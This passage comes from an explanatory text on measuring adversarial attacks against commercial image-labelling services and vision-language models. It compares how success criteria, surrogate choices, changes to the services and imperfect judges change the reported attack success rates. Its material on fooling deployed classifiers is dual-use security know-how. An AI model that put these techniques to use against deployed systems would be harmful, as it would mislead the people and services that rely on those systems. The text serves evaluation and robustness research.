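| mammal 93, dog 91, carnivore 86, beach 77 | no | no | yes |
| beach 82, sand 79, sea 71 | no | yes | yes |
| boat 84, dog 81, mammal 78 | yes | no | yes |

The first attack changed the scores of the top four tags by only a few points each, and "dog" is still in the list. After the second, "dog" is gone, but every remaining tag is true. Only the third produced a false tag. Suppose attack A produces the first result on 90 photographs out of 100 and attack B produces the second on 60. A's success rate is 30 points higher than B's if success means changing the top tag, but 60 points lower if it means removing the top three tags.

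Changing the top tag is the easiest of the three goals, because an attack that achieves either of the others also changes the top tag. The altered pictures that gave BASES its 91% could therefore score no higher on the other two goals, and might score far less. Rescoring them would not be a fair test of BASES, which stops as soon as the top tag changes, so the attack would have to be run again with the new goal.

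A real example from the SimBA test is similarly ambiguous. The original photograph showed camera equipment, and its tags included "camera accessory" (87%), "optical instrument" (66%), "gun" (61%) and "weapon" (53%). After the attack, "weapon" and "gun" ranked highest at 94% each. Both tags were already present before the attack, and "optical instrument" remained at 59%, although Guo and colleagues present the result as replacing camera tags with weapons.

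A label-only attack such as the Boundary Attack uses only whether each picture counts as a success, so any yes-or-no test on the service's list of tags can replace the label. The test might be whether "dog" is absent, or whether "boat" is among the first five tags. The attack starts from a picture that already passes the test, so its success rate depends on how close to the original the final picture must be.

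In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) developed a faster Boundary Attack and reported convincing perturbations on Google's service after a few hundred queries. In their targeted ImageNet test, which had a fixed $\ell_2$ limit, the same attack succeeded on 4% of images after 500 queries and on 85% after 15,000. Query counts for such attacks are hard to interpret without the success criterion and the distance limit.

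### Transfer attacks on four services

Mao and colleagues carried out a much larger test, using transfer attacks on the services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They tested object recognition on ten ImageNet classes and the classification of faces as male or female, which Google's service did not offer. They combined surrogates and attacks in 180 ways and applied each combination to 200 photographs, producing 36,000 altered pictures.

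To score the answers, they first had to connect each service's tags with the ten classes. For every class $c$, they looked at the service's answers to unaltered photographs and picked the tags that fitted, which form the set $M_c$. An answer $P$, made up of tags $l$ with scores $s$, matches the class if

$$\exists\,(l,s)\in P \quad \text{such that} \quad l \in M_c \ \text{ and } \ s > \sigma .$$

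The threshold $\sigma$ was 50% for Google and Amazon, and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which gave many of their tags low scores. The misclassification rate is the share of altered pictures whose answer no longer matches the original class. The matching rate is the share whose answer matches the wrong class that the surrogate assigned to the altered picture. One answer can count towards both rates or neither. In the invented example, if "dog", "mammal" and "carnivore" all stand for the dog class and the threshold is 50%, only the second answer is a misclassification. The third is a match if the surrogate's wrong class was "boat", even though "dog" is still in the list.

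These measures handle overlapping tags sensibly, but they depend on hand-picked tags. A missing synonym makes the misclassification rate too high, and an overly broad tag, such as "sports" for a baseball, makes it too low. Mao and colleagues acknowledge both errors and argue that they are small.

Averaged over all settings with ResNet surrogates, the misclassification rate was 23.2% for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for Amazon and 6.4% for Alibaba. Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the services by these figures, which depend on the chosen classes, tags and thresholds. The matching rates ranged from 2.9% for Baidu to 10.0% for Google. Because all four are significantly above zero, Mao and colleagues conclude that targeted transfer attacks can work on real services. But an unaltered photograph may also occasionally match a wrong class, so the matching rate before the attack would be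 a better baseline than zero.

### The same answers, two rankings

The study compared nine attacks, including FGSM, PGD and UAP. RFGSM adds random noise before the FGSM step. Step-LLC takes one step towards the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability, and LLC takes several. CW2 and BLB search for a small perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, while DeepFool searches for one that produces any wrong label. Mao and colleagues removed PGD's random start, which makes it the same as I-FGSM. The table gives the estimated effect of each attack on object recognition, in percentage points relative to UAP.

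| Attack | Misclassification rate | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step-LLC | +7.8 | −1.0 |
| FGSM | +7.3 | +2.1 |
| PGD | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| LLC | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| UAP | 0 | 0 |
| RFGSM | −0.0 | +2.4 |
| CW2 | −4.7 | −2.6 |
| BLB | −4.8 | −2.5 |
| DeepFool | −5.0 | +1.5 |

The two rankings are almost unrelated (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.06), although both come from the same altered pictures and the same answers. Many of the attacks are nearly tied, given standard errors of 0.5 to 0.6 points, but some reversals are clear. Step-LLC is 12.8 points ahead of DeepFool on misclassification but 2.5 points behind it on matching, and even the smaller difference is about four standard errors. This is the best evidence from commercial services that the choice of criterion can determine which attack looks better.

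Which surrogate to recommend also depends on the criterion. Pretraining the surrogate on all of ImageNet lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points but raised the matching rate by 2.0 points.

### Which laboratory findings held

Mao and colleagues compared their results with six conclusions from earlier experiments on known networks. They judged that one held, two partly held and three did not.

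| Laboratory conclusion | Result on the services | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM transfers at least as well as PGD, and PGD at least as well as CW | Single-step attacks did better than iterative ones | held |
| Untargeted attacks transfer easily, targeted ones almost never | Both succeeded at rates above zero | partly |
| A larger $\ell_\infty$ budget greatly improves transfer | The $\ell_2$ size of the change mattered much more | partly |
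| Simpler surrogates are better | A medium depth could be best | failed |
| VGG surrogates transfer to all targets, others mostly within their own family | No architecture dominated | failed |
| A larger gap between the surrogate's top two logits improves transfer | The gap between probabilities predicted success better | failed |

Single-step attacks had the clearest advantage on misclassification, where FGSM beat PGD by 7 points, but the two were level on the matching rate. Mao and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer poorly when they use too much information about the surrogate, which is consistent with the earlier finding that I-FGSM exploits the peculiarities of one network.

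Part of the advantage may simply be the size of the change. With $d$ pixel values, a perturbation within the budget satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\sqrt{d},$$

and it reaches this limit only if every value moves by the full $\epsilon$. FGSM moves nearly every value that far, whereas the steps of an iterative attack partly cancel. Across the experiments, the correlation between $\ell_2$ size and misclassification exceeded 0.8, while the correlation with $\ell_\infty$ size was at most 0.41.

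Mao and colleagues tested this idea with random noise. They randomly moved every pixel value up or down by the full budget, trying up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the surrogate. The method used no gradients, yet the misclassification rates were 39.1% for Google, 36.7% for Baidu, 25.4% for Alibaba and 16.5% for Amazon. The corresponding rates for FGSM, estimated from the regression behind the table, are only about 30%, 26%, 14% and 14%. The comparison is rough, since photographs on which noise fools a surrogate may be easier to attack than average. The budget was also 0.1, or 25.5/255, and Mao and colleagues admit that some of the noise was visible, so the test may partly measure how well the services cope with noisy photographs.

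The nine attacks also include neither a momentum attack nor any of the later methods that transform the image, so FGSM's success doesn't show that it is the best transfer attack. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, FGSM likewise beat I-FGSM on VGG-16, but the momentum attack beat both.

The old conclusion about targeted attacks came from images made on a single surrogate. Using several surrogates helps. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier test on Clarifai, another labelling service, in which 18% of targeted images made this way succeeded.

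The evidence about surrogate depth is weaker than the conclusion suggests. VGG-16 gave a misclassification rate 7.8 percentage points higher than VGG-11, but VGG-13 and VGG-19 were no better than VGG-11. A single unusually good network could produce this pattern. ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers performed about equally on the object task, and the 18-layer version was the best on faces.

The finding that no architecture was best is also open to some doubt. The published regressions imply that FGSM on a pretrained VGG-16 caused about 37% misclassification, averaged over the four services, compared with about 20% on a pretrained ResNet. These estimates add up separate effects and ignore interactions, so they could be far off. But they suggest that VGG-16 had a real advantage over the ResNets, at least for this attack. They don't cover Inception-v3, the third architecture in the comparison.

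Logit gaps are not comparable between networks, because multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes the gap between the top two ten times as large without changing any label. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits the problem. In one test on Amazon's service, raising the required logit gap from 60 to 200 lost about a quarter of the adversarial images and didn't improve the success rate of the rest.

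The choice of service explained about 64% of the variation in misclassification rates, and the choice of attack another 24%. Adversarially training the surrogate, which makes a large difference against RobustBench models, changed the rate by only about one percentage point.

### Measurements on a service that changes

All these results describe services as they were between 2018 and 2022. A company can replace the model behind its service without notice, and Amazon's documentation said that Rekognition continued to learn from new data. Nobody outside the company can rerun an old version, and the published rates don't measure how vulnerable the services are now.

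This also affects comparisons between attacks. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* sets the 2.9 queries of BASES against the 8 that an earlier paper reported for TREMBA, with the same criterion and the same budget of 12/255. But the two attacks ran at different times. Let $s_A(T)$ be the performance of attack $A$ on version $T$ of the service. The difference between a new attack $B$ on the new version and an old attack $A$ on the old version is

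$$s_B(T_2)-s_A(T_1)=\big[s_B(T_2)-s_A(T_2)\big]+\big[s_A(T_2)-s_A(T_1)\big].$$

When an old attack and a new one are tested on different versions of a labelling service, the difference in their results reflects both the difference between the attacks and the change in the service. To separate the two, an evaluator has to rerun the old attack on the new version, ideally on the same days and with the same photographs as the new attack. Resubmitting the unaltered photographs would also show whether the tags had changed without any attack.

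The success of transfer attacks is easier to track over time than that of query attacks. Transfer attacks create their images without using the service's answers, so researchers can send the same files to every new version and rescore any saved answers under another criterion. A query attack fits its image to one version. If that image fails a year later, the service may have become more robust, or its decision boundaries may have moved and it may still be vulnerable to a new run of the same attack.

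### Models that answer in sentences

Vision-language models describe images in free text, which makes a successful attack even harder to define. If a model describes the altered photograph of the dog on the beach as "a puppy running on sand", an automated check for the word "dog" would count the attack as a success, but a person would not. "An animal near the sea" is vague but true, and people may disagree about how to count it. "A dog in a small boat" includes both the correct object and the attacker's target.

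A judge that makes mistakes does not necessarily change the ranking. Let $s$ be an attack's true success rate, $m$ the share of successes that the judge misses, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is

$$\hat s = (1-m)\,s + f\,(1-s).$$

If $m$ and $f$ are the same for every attack and add up to less than 1, the order of the attacks stays the same and the gaps between their success rates are multiplied by $1-m-f$. The order can change if the judge makes more mistakes on one attack's answers than on another's. Suppose attack A truly succeeds on 50% of the pictures and attack B on 40%, and the judge misses 10% of the successes of both. The judge also counts 5% of A's failures as successes, since most of them lead to plain descriptions, and 30% of B's, since they often lead to vague ones. The measured rates are then 47.5% for A and 54% for B.

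To detect this, an evaluator can have people score a sample of answers from each attack, without telling them which attack produced which answer, and estimate $m$ and $f$ separately for each attack. An error rate from one pooled sample would hide the difference between the attacks. The same check would work for the hand-picked tags of Mao and colleagues, whose gaps may also favour some attacks over others.
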